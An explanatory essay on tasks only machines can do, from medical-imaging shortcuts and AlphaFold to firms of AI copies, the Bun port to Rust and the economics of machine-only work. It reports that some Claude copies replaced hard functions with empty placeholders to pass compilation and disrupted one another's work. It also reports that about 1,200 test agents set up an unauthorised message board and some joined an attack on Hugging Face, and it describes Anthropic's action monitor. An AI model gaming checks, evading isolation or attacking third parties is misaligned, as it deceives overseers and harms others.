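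In the 1950s and 1960s, laboratories employed teams to do similar work by eye, scanning photographs of particle tracks and picking out the unusual ones. If a scanner needed 10 seconds per picture, keeping up with 40 million pictures a second would take 400 million people at any moment, or 1.2 billion in three shifts. That would be possible in principle, though absurdly expensive, if laboratories could store the pictures until the scanners had looked at them. Without storage, no number of people would be enough, because in 2.5 microseconds a signal from the eye has barely started on its way to the brain.

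Web search has a looser deadline because a search company can read and index pages before anyone asks a question. The million readers imagined at the start could in principle do that work, but they would still need to reread pages that changed and find the right one within a second. For both tasks, the volume alone would make human work too expensive, and people could not meet the deadline at any price.

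The trigger is good at keeping the kinds of crossings physicists designed it to keep. They can check this by saving a small random sample of crossings, which shows what the rules would have discarded. Both the rules and the sample could still miss a rare particle with an unexpected signature, and nobody could recover the data later. To reduce this risk, the team that runs CMS, the other large detector, began using a small neural network in the first stage of its trigger in 2024. The network learned what ordinary crossings look like and flags those that differ.

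### Patterns that people cannot see

Eye doctors had looked at photographs of the retina for more than a century without noticing that they reveal a patient's sex. *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning* (Poplin et al., 2018) describes a neural network, trained on photographs from 284,335 patients, that estimates a patient's age, sex, blood pressure and other characteristics from one colour photograph of the retina. Given one photograph of a man and one of a woman, the network correctly told which was which 97% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Its estimates of age were off by 3.26 years on average.

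Doctors don't need a network to find out a patient's sex, but the result shows that the photographs contain information experts had missed, some of which could be medically useful. Poplin and colleagues also used the network to predict who would have a heart attack or another serious cardiac event within five years. It ranked pairs of patients correctly 70% of the time, compared with 72% for a standard risk score based on age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol. The network could recognise several of those risk factors in the photograph, so it may have found little about the heart that doctors couldn't learn from a short questionnaire and a blood pressure cuff.

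Later work confirmed that networks can recognise sex from photographs of the retina, but with lower accuracy on unfamiliar patients. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot et al., 2021) tested a network on patients from a different source than its training data. It was right for 85% of healthy eyes but only 69% of eyes with disease in the fovea, the small pit at the centre of the retina that gives sharp vision. This suggests that the network relies partly on the fovea. People may be unable to see such a pattern only because nobody has trained for it, and they might be able to learn it once they know that it exists. Professional chicken sexers, for example, learn through practice and immediate correction to sort newly hatched chicks by differences that most people cannot see.

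In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans. Given X-rays from two patients, only one of whom was of a particular race, the networks identified that patient 91% to 99% of the time, including on data from other hospitals. Radiologists cannot do this from the image. The researchers tested obvious explanations, such as differences in body mass or in how common certain diseases were, but none of these predicted race nearly as well. The networks could still predict race after the researchers had filtered the images so heavily that a person could no longer recognise them as X-rays.

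The way hospitals take X-rays, rather than an unknown anatomical difference, may partly explain how the networks predict race. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024) showed that technical factors such as image processing and field of view affected the predictions. If hospitals tend to examine different groups of patients with different equipment or settings, a network can use traces of the equipment as a clue to race. These traces do not explain the whole result, and nobody has fully identified what the networks use.

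A clue that gives the right answer for the wrong reason is called a shortcut. Zech and colleagues (2018) reported a clear case in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. A network could identify an X-ray's hospital system almost perfectly. About 34% of the X-rays from one hospital showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from another, so the hospital was a strong clue to the diagnosis.

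We can calculate how much a program gains from knowing which hospital an X-ray came from. If two hospitals each supply 1,000 X-rays, with 340 cases of pneumonia in the first set and 10 in the second, a program could ignore the lungs and rate every X-ray from the first hospital as more suspicious than any from the second. Given a random patient with pneumonia and a random patient without it, the program ranks them correctly whenever the sick patient comes from the first hospital and the healthy one from the second, which happens with probability 340/350 × 990/1,650 ≈ 0.58. When both come from the same hospital, which happens about 41% of the time, it guesses and is right half the time. Its overall score is 0.58 + 0.41/2 ≈ 0.79, which would look like real medical skill, but the program would be useless for comparing patients within either hospital.

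Shortcuts can even produce obviously absurd results. In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. Given one patient who avoided beer and one who didn't, the network identified which was which 73% of the time. For refried beans, the figure was 63%. Knees presumably don't show what people eat, but the networks could also recognise characteristics such as the patient's sex and the clinic, which may be related to diet. If the researchers had chosen a more plausible target, such as a future disease, the same accuracy might have been mistaken for a discovery.

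More recent models have the same problem. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025), Yang and colleagues found that a chest X-ray model recognised patients' demographic characteristics much better than radiologists did. It also missed disease more often in some groups, especially Black women. The study does not prove that the model's ability to recognise demographics caused these errors, but it shows why a superhuman ability can be unwelcome. Doctors cannot see race in the image themselves, so they cannot tell whether it influenced the model's diagnosis.

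When experts cannot see the pattern, researchers have to test a claimed discovery in other ways. A good first test is to use patients from hospitals that contributed no training data, since many shortcuts stop working there. Researchers can also change one feature at a time, as Lotter did with image processing, to see whether the prediction changes. If a pattern survives such tests, no number of untrained people could spot it by looking, though people with rulers and statistics might still find it once a machine has shown there is something to look for.

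### Many interacting variables

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. The order of the amino acids is easy to read from DNA, but the shape is hard to work out because each part of the chain can affect many others. If each of 100 amino acids could take just three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. A chain of 300 amino acids has 44,850 pairs that might attract, repel or block one another. People can keep only about four items in mind at once, so no one can weigh all these interactions together.

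AlphaFold, which Morris and colleagues rate as superhuman, takes in a protein's amino acid sequence. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) explains how it works. The program first searches databases for similar proteins from other species and lines up their sequences. If the 87th amino acid tends to differ between species whenever the 20th does, the two probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one would spoil the fit unless the other changed too.

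AlphaFold's neural network keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids and updates it repeatedly. It learns to make the entries consistent. For example, if A is close to B and B is close to C, A cannot be far from C. The network uses this table to calculate each atom's position in three dimensions and to estimate how reliable each part of the result is.

In 2020 AlphaFold took part in a competition to predict protein shapes that laboratories had determined but not yet published. Its typical error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method.

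No person can look at a sequence of 300 letters and describe the protein's shape this accurately. But people have helped to work out protein structures with the aid of software. In 2011, players of *Foldit*, a computer game about folding proteins, produced a model that helped scientists determine the structure of a viral protein after more than a decade of failed attempts. The players were good at spotting promising rearrangements, and the software calculated how well each one fitted together.

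Laboratories usually determine a protein's shape by firing X-rays at a crystal of it or by imaging frozen samples with an electron microscope. Jumper and colleagues wrote that one structure takes months to years of work and that about 100,000 different proteins had known structures. In 2022 DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute expanded a free database of AlphaFold's predictions to more than 200 million. The institute considered about 35% of them highly accurate, or roughly as good as an experimental structure. Even at one month per structure, one person would need more than 16 million years to determine 200 million structures by experiment.

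| Time per structure | All 200 million proteins | The most accurate 35% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 100 million | 35 million |
| 1 year | 200 million | 70 million |
| 4 years | 800 million | 280 million |

At a year per structure, a million trained people would need 200 years for the whole database, or 70 years for the most accurate part. People could therefore do most of this work, but it would take far too much labor. For some proteins, no number of people would be enough, because the proteins do not form usable crystals or have no fixed shape. However, AlphaFold's predictions are often least reliable for those without a fixed shape.

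These figures don't measure the work AlphaFold saved, since no laboratory would have studied most of these proteins. They also leave out the human work that went into the program. AlphaFold learned from structures that scientists had spent about half a century collecting, so it extended their work to proteins that nobody had time to study.

A prediction also can't fully replace an experiment. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger et al., 2023) compared AlphaFold's predictions with the raw maps from X-ray experiments. Many matched closely, but some had parts in the wrong place, even where the program had marked them as very reliable. The original program left out drugs and other molecules that can change a protein's shape when they attach to it.

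AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, and several similar programs can include such molecules, but they seem to work partly by copying from similar structures in their training data. In *Have protein-ligand co-folding methods moved beyond memorisation?* (2025), Škrinjar and colleagues tested these programs on structures released after the programs were trained. Accuracy fell sharply when a molecule attached to its protein in a way unlike anything in the training data. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions* (2025), Masters, Mahmoud and Lill replaced the amino acids that hold a molecule in place with ones that should no longer hold it, or should even block the space. The programs often put the molecule in the same place anyway, apparently because that was its position in similar proteins in the training data.

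Predicting the shape of a single ordinary protein is nearly a solved problem in late 2026. Drug companies often want to know how a new drug will attach to an unfamiliar protein, but predicting this is not close to solved, so they still need experiments.

### The non-human skills in "Levels of AGI"

In 2023, Morris and colleagues suggested three abilities that a superintelligence might have and people lack: decoding thoughts from brain signals, making high-quality predictions from large volumes of data, and communicating with animals. The evidence since then varies greatly among the three.

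Decoding brain signals has progressed furthest, at least for people who are trying to speak. Surgeons place small electrodes in the part of the brain that controls the speech muscles. A neural network turns the electrical activity into probable speech sounds, and a language model turns those into words. In a trial that Card and colleagues published in 2024, such a system correctly decoded 97.5% of the words of a man who could barely speak because of a nerve disease. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a newer study in which one participant used such a system independently at home over a long period.

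Decoding attempted speech differs from reading thoughts, however. The survey also describes 2025 work by Kunz and colleagues on inner speech, the words people say silently to themselves. Their system could decode sentences in real time when participants imagined saying them on cue, but it could not recover complete, intelligible sentences when participants were thinking freely. One of the studies Morris and colleagues cited used brain scans instead of implants to recover the gist of stories people heard or imagined. The method needed many hours of training with each person and failed when the person did not cooperate.

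Some claims about brain decoding also rest on shortcuts. Several systems appeared to turn scalp recordings (EEG) into text. In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, Jo and colleagues (2024) fed such models random noise, and they did about as well as on real recordings. During testing, the models had received the correct previous words of each sentence, so they could guess the next one without using the brain signal. The speech implants pass a much harder test, because their users can hold conversations that nobody else knows in advance.

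No person could do what the implants do. People cannot interpret the signals from hundreds of electrodes by looking at them, and a conversation allows only seconds for each sentence. A team of scientists could spend months analysing a recording, but the result would come too late for somebody who wants to answer a question.

For prediction, the source that Morris and colleagues cited found the opposite. Schoenegger and Park (2023), in *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, entered GPT-4 in a forecasting tournament about world events. It was significantly less accurate than the median forecast of the human participants, and no better than answering 50% to every question. Models have improved a great deal since. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported results from ForecastBench, a running test in which lower scores are better. The best language model scored 0.101,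 and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in such tournaments, scored 0.081. The institute's trend line projected that models would catch up around late 2026. Even if they have, people also forecast elections and wars, so the models would be better at a human skill rather than have a non-human one.

Forecasting huge numbers of separate cases is closer to what Morris and colleagues had in mind. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (2025), Shmatko and colleagues trained a model on the medical histories of about 400,000 people in the UK. From one person's record, it estimates the future risk of more than 1,000 diseases at once. It correctly ranked pairs of people of similar age by risk about 76% of the time on average, and did somewhat worse on Danish records. Some predictions reflected how the data had been collected, such as whether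 a diagnosis came from a hospital or a family doctor. Doctors could estimate many of these risks one at a time, so the main obstacle to people doing this work is cost. In weather forecasting, people would also be too slow.

The evidence is weakest for communication with animals. In April 2025 Google announced DolphinGemma, a model that learned from recordings of wild dolphins to predict which sound comes next. It can do this without anyone knowing what the sounds mean. Later that year, Beguš and colleagues reported that sperm whale clicks have patterns resembling human vowels, but they did not translate the clicks.

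The best evidence of meaning comes from *African elephants address one another with individually specific name-like calls* (Pardo and colleagues, 2024), in which researchers trained a statistical model to identify which elephant a call was meant for. It was right 27.5% of the time, compared with about 8% for a model trained on scrambled data. Because calls to the same elephant may share a setting or a mood, the model could have relied on those instead. The researchers therefore played recordings to 17 elephants, which responded more strongly to calls originally addressed to them, a result that a quirk in the recordings is unlikely to explain.

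People have also worked out some animal signals without AI. In the 1940s Karl von Frisch discovered, mainly by watching marked bees, that honeybees dance to show one another the direction and distance of food. Machines can search far more recordings than a biologist could listen to, but no published system can yet hold anything like a conversation with an animal. It is also unclear how much most animals have to say, and therefore how much a machine could ever decode.

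## What can many copies of a machine do that an organisation of people cannot?

A single copy of AlphaFold, or of the network that controls the shape of a fusion plasma, can do something no person can. Other tasks that only machines can do require many copies, and some of these would be possible even if each copy were no more capable than an ordinary employee. The fair comparison for a thousand copies is a firm with a thousand employees.

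Two lists of the advantages of being software predate today's language models. Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) includes faster hardware, copying, better communication and the direct transfer of skills. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists many of the same advantages and adds that copies could pool their memories and share a single goal. In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applies such ideas to business. He imagines that AIs can do nearly anything a person can do, and that they hold every job in a company, including chief executive. He is only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

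### What software makes possible

Training an expert takes years and produces only one expert. Patel points out that a company could copy its best AI engineer a million times, keeping the engineer's judgement intact, or copy a whole team that works well together. In Second Thoughts, Newman adds that a team of AIs would never have to wait for the one member who understands some part of a project, because it could copy that member's memories. Suppose a software fault shuts down 5,000 hospitals at once and only one engineer knows how to repair it. If that engineer is an AI, its copies could start work in every hospital immediately, whereas a firm of people would first have to train 4,999 more engineers.

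Bostrom suggests that copies could synchronise their memories, so that each knows everything the others learned in the past hour. If 10,000 people in a firm each wrote a page a day about what they had learned, reading every page at a minute each would take 167 hours. Firms therefore pass on summaries, which leave out details that seemed unimportant. Copies that gave medical advice and shared a memory might notice an odd detail that came up in only three of a million conversations, each with a different copy, and always before the same illness. They would need a good way to merge what they had learned. Patel expects copies to exchange summaries or internal representations, or even to edit one another's networks, but his closest existing example is Tesla's driving software, which is retrained on the records of millions of drivers.

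A company can also save a program's state and later restart it from the same point. This could help with a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. A buyer wants to inspect a secret invention before paying for it, but has little reason to pay after seeing it. An AI could study the invention, report only whether it is worth the price, and then return to its saved state from before the inspection. A human expert can promise not to use the secret but cannot forget it. The seller would still need proof that nobody had kept a copy of the AI that had seen the invention.

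With faster hardware, software can do more work before a deadline. If a copy worked 50 times as fast as a person, it could do 100 hours of planning in the two hours before a flood reached a town. A firm that assigned 50 planners to the same job would not finish in two hours if each step depended on the one before.

A chief executive can hire more advisers but still has only so many hours to read their reports. An AI in the same job could be given more computation. Patel suggests that Google might spend $100 billion a year on computation for a single AI chief executive, which could read every line of the company's code and compare 1,000 strategies in five minutes. No human executive could do this, however many staff they had. But the AI would still have to guess how regulators and competitors would react.

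Patel thinks the largest difference may be that whole firms could reproduce. He quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who argues that excellent companies fail to take over every market because they consist of people and cannot copy themselves. A firm made of software could start a hundred subsidiaries with the same skills and habits, then copy the most successful. Patel still doubts that one firm would take over the whole economy, since a very large firm needs profits and losses from outside to judge whether its plans are working. He also expects shareholders to find it harder to supervise AI managers who know far more than they do.

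### Why varied people can beat identical machines

Patel largely assumes that copies would work well together. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, instead treats coordination as a separate skill that an AI may have or lack. In its model, each person and each AI has a capability profile made up of several task skills and a coordination score. Firms hire from a fixed number of people and can rent any number of copies of one AI at a fixed price per copy. A firm survives only if it covers its costs and no new firm could profitably undercut it.

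The paper's main example has 14 people in three roles.

| Role | Number of people | Coding | Writing | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | 6 | 9 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Writer | 6 | 1 | 9 | 0.75 |
| Coordinator | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |

The firm makes a product that needs both coding and writing. If the average coding skill of its members is a and their average writing skill is b, its competence is

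L = 2 / (1/a + 1/b).

This formula gives a low result if either skill is low. A coder working alone has a competence of 2/(1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8, and so does a writer. Three coders and three writers together average 5 in both skills, so the group's competence is 5, although no one's skills have improved.

Suppose an AI scores 3 in both skills. It is more competent than any of the 14 people alone, but a team of its copies also averages 3 in each skill and does worse than the mixed human team. A jagged AI that scores 6 in coding and 2 in writing also has a competence of 3, and more copies do not help because they are all equally bad at writing. At the same level of coordination, an AI would need a competence above 5 to produce more per member than the balanced team of specialists.

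An AI can lower people's pay even when it doesn't take their jobs. When Imas and colleagues add an AI that matches the average person's competence and coordination, all 14 people keep their jobs, but competition from the AI lowers the price of what they make. The specialists' wages fall from 4.15 to 2.90, and the coordinators' from 2.41 to 1.30.

One weakness of this argument is that the formal model contains only one type of AI. A developer could train one version for coding and another for writing. If they had the same profiles as the human specialists, a balanced team of them would also reach a competence of 5. Patel expects firms to make such specialised copies. The human advantage would then depend on whether the versions had different weaknesses, which is doubtful if they came from the same original model.

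### Why the firm stops at seven copies

In the example, a firm with m members and average coordination c produces

L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1 + m)^(c−1)

per member. The second factor is the benefit of dividing up the work, which grows quickly at first and then levels off. The third is the cost of keeping track of more colleagues, which gets worse as the firm grows if c is below 1. Output per member is highest when

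m = 1.75/(1 − c) − 1.

Competence does not appear in this formula. If the AI's coordination equals the human average of about 0.78, the best size for a firm of AIs is about seven copies. Raising the AI's task skills above the best person's score of 9 makes each copy much more productive but does not change the best size, while better coordination increases it.

| Average coordination | Best number of members |
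|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 |
| 0.78 | 7 |
| 0.90 | 16 or 17 |
| 0.95 | 34 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

If a firm's output grows as its size raised to a power above 1, a larger firm always produces more per member. At a power of 1.25, for example, a very large AI firm could produce 32 times as much as a smaller one for about 16 times the cost. One firm can then supply almost an entire large market at a lower cost than several smaller ones, even if its AI is not especially good at coding or writing. People may still find work in smaller markets, where no firm can sell enough to benefit from being so large.

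Coordination also affects how suddenly people lose their jobs. In one variation, Imas and colleagues raise the AI's task skills, and a mixed firm gradually reduces its human specialists to none. In another, they raise the AI's coordination, and all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once when it reaches about 0.85, because all-AI firms can then undercut all-human firms.

Imas and colleagues repeatedly warn against reading their results as forecasts for real firms. The figure of seven follows from the 1.75 in the formula and from the choice to give the AI average human coordination. Replacing 1.75 with 3.5 would give a best size of 15. Competence has no effect on the best size because greater skill is assumed to raise output by the same proportion in firms of every size. In practice, more skilled workers may also need less checking, which would make larger teams worthwhile.

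Imas and colleagues do cite evidence that today's AIs coordinate badly. In one study, groups of language models failed at 41% to 87% of their tasks, because of problems such as information lost when one model handed work to another. In another, adding agents (AIs that carry out tasks with some independence) lowered performance on step-by-step planning by 39% to 70%. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, credits coordination between agents with less than 10% of recent breakthroughs by leading models.

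### The port of Bun

Agents need less coordination when a job divides into many separate pieces. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, used copies of Anthropic's AI model Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the agents translated 535,496 lines in 11 days. He used about 50 automated workflows over that time, running at most four at once, with about 64 agents between them.

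Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig code in Rust, and Claude recorded the results in a guide for the other agents. A second document listed how long the program needs to keep various pieces of data in memory. After a trial on three files, the agents translated all 1,448. In a typical team of four, one agent wrote the code, two looked for mistakes and one made the corrections. The reviewers saw only the proposed change, not the reasoning behind it. The Rust compiler, which checks code before it can run, then found about 16,000 errors for the agents to fix. Finally, the agents worked through Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks.

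The copies did not cooperate smoothly by themselves. Within two minutes of starting on the full set of files, some ran commands that disrupted the others' unfinished work, so Sumner forbade those commands. When he asked for code that compiled, some copies replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders. The computer also ran out of disk space and crashed several times. For most of the 11 days, Sumner watched for such problems and changed the instructions when he found one.

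Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, during which they could not have fixed bugs or added features. At 260 working days each, that is 780 days of work, so finishing in 11 days would take about 70 engineers even if they divided the work perfectly. Bun could not have hired 70 people who already knew its code. People could have done the translation slowly, but Sumner writes that Bun would never have done it that way.

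All these figures are self-reported. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release Anthropic model. No human team did the same translation for comparison. Willison (2026) provides a partial outside check. He searched the files of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found the names of 563 Rust files, which suggests that the new Bun is running on ordinary users' computers. This supports the claim that the translation works, but not the estimate of how much labour it saved.

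The project is strong evidence that one person can direct dozens of copies when a detailed guide and an automatic check already exist. It is weaker evidence about work that agents cannot divide into files, or about new products with no earlier version to test against.

### Anthropic's 30,000 agents

*Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August. That is as many workers as a large company has, but the agents may not have worked as one organisation, since many may have been helping different employees with unrelated tasks.

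According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic rated 26% of its AI research and development as work that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the measured work was fully autonomous.

The agents also made too many decisions for people to check one by one. Mint reports that an automatic monitor screened every action before the agents carried it out. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 records of agents' activity a week for further automatic review, and people looked at about 50 of the most serious cases. An organisation this large therefore depends on machines for nearly all of its supervision. These figures also come from Anthropic, and they do not show how many harmful actions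 the monitor missed.

### Errors that all the copies share

If copies of a machine tend to make the same mistakes, asking more of them adds little. Suppose that each copy's estimates are right on average, with an error variance of σ², and that the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ. If n copies average their answers, the mean squared error is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

In the earlier example of repair times, averaging four independent estimates cut the mean squared error from 25 to 6.25. With four copies whose errors have a correlation of 0.6, it falls only to 25 × (0.6 + 0.1) = 17.5. A thousand copies would bring it to just above 15, and no number of copies could bring it below 15.

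Shared mistakes may have affected the Bun port too. The translation introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. Sumner explains that most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a line that checked a condition also did necessary work, which stopped happening because Rust removes such checks from the finished program. The agents that wrote the code, the agents that reviewed it and the existing tests all missed these faults before the new version became Bun's main code. Human programmers might have missed them too, but reviewers with different experience would have had a chance of noticing different things.

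A shared mistake can also become dangerous if agents act on it together. Imas and colleagues describe a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, set up an unauthorised message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages based on false beliefs about how the test would be graded, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The paper presents this as a failure of coordination, because the agents abandoned their assigned tasks. But the agents also organised themselves in large numbers, which makes it harder to conclude that they are simply bad at working together.

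A firm can make shared errors less likely by using models from different developers, giving agents different information or checking their work independently. Each of these is more complicated than using identical copies.

### The cost of running copies

Patel writes that another copy of an excellent engineer would cost pennies, though he accepts that the supply of computing power would limit how many a firm could run. Running the software is still expensive today, although copying it is cheap. The Bun port would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. That is about $10 an hour for each of the 64 agents if they all ran continuously for 11 days, and more if some were idle. At $10 an hour, 30,000 agents would cost an outside customer $7.2 million a day. This is a rough estimate, because agents use very different amounts of computation and Anthropic does not pay its own public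 prices.

For Bun, the price was low compared with the likely salaries of three engineers for a year. A buyer could instead spend the same money on letting one agent think for longer. Imas and colleagues cite work by Toby Ord in which adding agents brought only about half as much improvement as extending one agent's reasoning. Running thousands of copies therefore makes most sense when there are thousands of separate tasks.

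### Steps that have to wait

Some steps cannot start until others have finished. If a fraction s of a job has to happen in sequence and n copies share the rest equally, the job gets faster by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n).

Under Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, the steps that must happen in sequence limit how much extra copies can speed up a job. If those steps make up 10% of the job, 64 copies make it about 8.8 times as fast, and even a million copies cannot make it more than 10 times as fast. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has run into this limit because people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. The company could let AIs do the reviewing too, as Sumner did, but it would then depend more on the copies not sharing blind spots.

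Software cannot remove some of the other delays. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* summarises a 2026 paper in which Anthropic acknowledges that even a self-improving AI could not quickly learn what a drug does over decades of use. In Second Thoughts, Newman imagines a million copies of an AI as gifted as Einstein. With enough laboratories and patients, they could design many experiments and run them side by side, but they could not shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

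## When does a task that only machines can do become paid work?

A machine may be able to do something no person can without anybody wanting to pay for it. Somebody will normally pay for a task only if its value, V, is greater than the cost of the cheapest way of doing it:

V > min(c_h, c_m),

where c_h is the cost of having people do the task and c_m the cost of using a machine. If people cannot do it at all, c_h is infinite, and only the machine's cost matters.

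Suppose a company has a million old maintenance reports, and the information in each is worth $0.50 to it. Reading a report costs $10 if a person does it and $0.05 if a machine does. Hiring readers would cost $10 million for $500,000 of information, so the company never employed any. The machine can read all the reports for $50,000, which leaves a surplus of $450,000, and no reader loses a job.

The machine costs 1/200 as much as a person, but whether it replaces anyone also depends on the value of the task.

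| Value of reading one report | Before the machine | After the machine |
|---|---|---|
| $12 | People read the reports | The machine replaces them |
| $0.50 | Nobody reads them | The machine does new work |
| $0.04 | Nobody reads them | Nobody reads them |

Real examples often look like the middle row. *The Turing Transformation* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2023) cites research in which automatic translation increased eBay sellers' exports by 17.5%. People can translate listings too, but few sellers would pay a translator to do it for a second-hand lamp, so most of this work was probably new.

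New work can also appear suddenly when prices fall steadily. Genewein and colleagues cited estimates that the price of a fixed level of AI performance falls at least fivefold a year. At a fivefold yearly drop, if the machine had started at $10 per report, it would have cost $2 after one year, still too much, and $0.40 after two. The company would have bought nothing for nearly two years and then had all one million reports read at once.

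The machine's fee is rarely the only cost. In *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, Garicano (2025) calls the expense of turning a messy need into a task that an AI can attempt the "packaging cost", which includes specifying the job, providing the data and verifying the result. If the company had to spend $300,000 on scanning the reports and setting up checks, its surplus would fall to $150,000. With fewer than about 667,000 reports ($300,000/$0.45), the project would lose money. Machine-only work is therefore likely to appear first where the same task repeats many times.

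Mistakes also add to the cost. If the machine misreads 2% of the reports and each mistake costs $20, the average loss is $0.40 per report, which leaves a surplus of only $0.05. At an error rate of 3%, the company would lose money by having the machine read the reports.

### What price indexes miss

Economists measure the gain from a new good by starting at its reservation price, the lowest price at which nobody would buy it. In our example this is $0.50, the price at which the company would no longer gain by buying. At the machine's price of $0.05, the company gains $0.45 on each of a million reports, or $450,000. The $9.95 million difference between the machine's bill and what human readers would have charged overstates the gain, because the company would never have paid the readers.

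If households bought a similar service at $0.05 per use, official statistics would record $50,000 of spending but not the other $450,000 of benefit. A price index could in principle treat the arrival of the service as a fall in price from $0.50 to $0.05, but statisticians can track a price only after sales begin, so they usually miss the first and largest fall.

A similar problem arises when a new product replaces an old one. The BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* gives the example of travellers who switch from ships to planes. If they willingly pay twice as much because flying is faster and more convenient, it makes little sense for inflation statistics to record that the cost of the journey has doubled.

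Nordhaus (1994), in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, tested how large such errors can become by estimating the price of light itself instead of the prices of candles, lamps and bulbs. He measured light in lumen-hours, where one lumen-hour is the light a one-lumen source gives off in an hour. According to the BBC, a candle gives off 13 lumens, so one that burns for ten hours produces 130 lumen-hours. In a radio programme carried by WFDD, the presenters say a day's work bought 10 minutes of light in Babylonian times, and Nordhaus says it bought about five hours from kerosene lamps in the nineteenth century.

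Nordhaus compared his price of light with a traditional index and found that the index had overstated price growth since about 1800 by a factor of 900 to 1,600. If such an index showed no change over the period, light would have become roughly a thousand times cheaper.

Suppose candlelight costs 1 cent per lumen-hour and light from a new lamp costs 0.1 cents. A price index follows the price of candles until most people have switched, then follows the price of lamps. If both prices are steady, the index doesn't move, although everyone who switched pays a tenth as much for the same light. After three switches of this kind, the index would overstate the price of light by a factor of 1,000.

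Light suited this method unusually well because a lumen-hour from a bulb does much the same job as a lumen-hour from a candle. A machine-only service with no predecessor, such as web search, has no such unit, so economists have to estimate its reservation price from surveys or from how demand changes with price. These estimates are least reliable at high prices, where few people buy.

### Who keeps the surplus?

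Many companies sold lamps and bulbs, so competition gave customers much of the benefit of cheaper light. Cunningham expects a different outcome when AI produces new knowledge, such as a faster algorithm or a better way to make a drug. He thinks AI companies will sell existing knowledge to everyone but may keep new knowledge exclusive.

His model has L people, each with one unit of labour, who all make the same good. A recipe's cost is the labour needed to make one unit of the good. If c₁ is the cost of the best recipe anyone knows and c₂ the cost of the second-best person's recipe, then

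output = L/c₁

profit = (1/c₁ − 1/c₂)(L − 1).

Suppose 101 people each work one day, and one of them owns a recipe that makes a unit in half a day. Everyone else's recipe takes a whole day. The owner of the better recipe hires the other 100 people, who can each produce two units a day with it. A rival could pay them at most one unit a day, so the owner pays each worker one unit and keeps the other. Total output is 202 units and profit is 100. If everyone learned the better recipe, output would still be 202, but the profit would disappear and each person would get two units.

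Now suppose an AI finds a recipe that needs only a quarter of a day, which raises output to 404. If only the current leader buys it, the leader's profit rises to (4 − 1) × 100 = 300. If the leader and a rival both buy it, they bid up wages until neither makes a profit. A buyer will therefore pay a lot for the recipe if nobody else has it and almost nothing if a competitor has it too.

Cunningham concludes that AI companies will probably use such discoveries themselves or license them to partners. He quotes OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, who predicted in January 2026 that licensing and payment by results would become more common in fields such as drug discovery. He also points to Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 on speeding up a program, in which the model achieved a 427-fold speedup with an experimental set-up and 190-fold with the standard one. The difference may show only that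 the newer tools weren't ready for customers.

The record is mixed. Google's own infrastructure runs algorithms that AlphaEvolve improved, as Cunningham would expect, but DeepMind and its partner gave away AlphaFold's database of protein structures. Exclusivity may also not last long if several companies have similar AI systems. A rival that finds nearly the same recipe a month later brings c₂ close to c₁ and removes most of the profit. Cunningham therefore expects companies to rush to patent discoveries. He suspects such patents could be inefficient, because somebody would have made the discoveries anyway.

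His model is only a sketch, with a single good, and he acknowledges that its results depend on whether a seller can credibly promise not to sell the same knowledge again. But it shows why a machine-only task can be very valuable without becoming a service that anyone can buy.

### The Turing Trap

Workers may not share in the surplus either. As machines imitate people more closely, employers can replace workers more easily, and workers lose bargaining power. People's incomes then depend on the decisions of those who control the machines. These owners can turn their wealth into political power, which makes the arrangement hard for everyone else to change. Brynjolfsson calls this the Turing Trap, after Alan Turing's proposal to test whether a machine could pass for a human in conversation.

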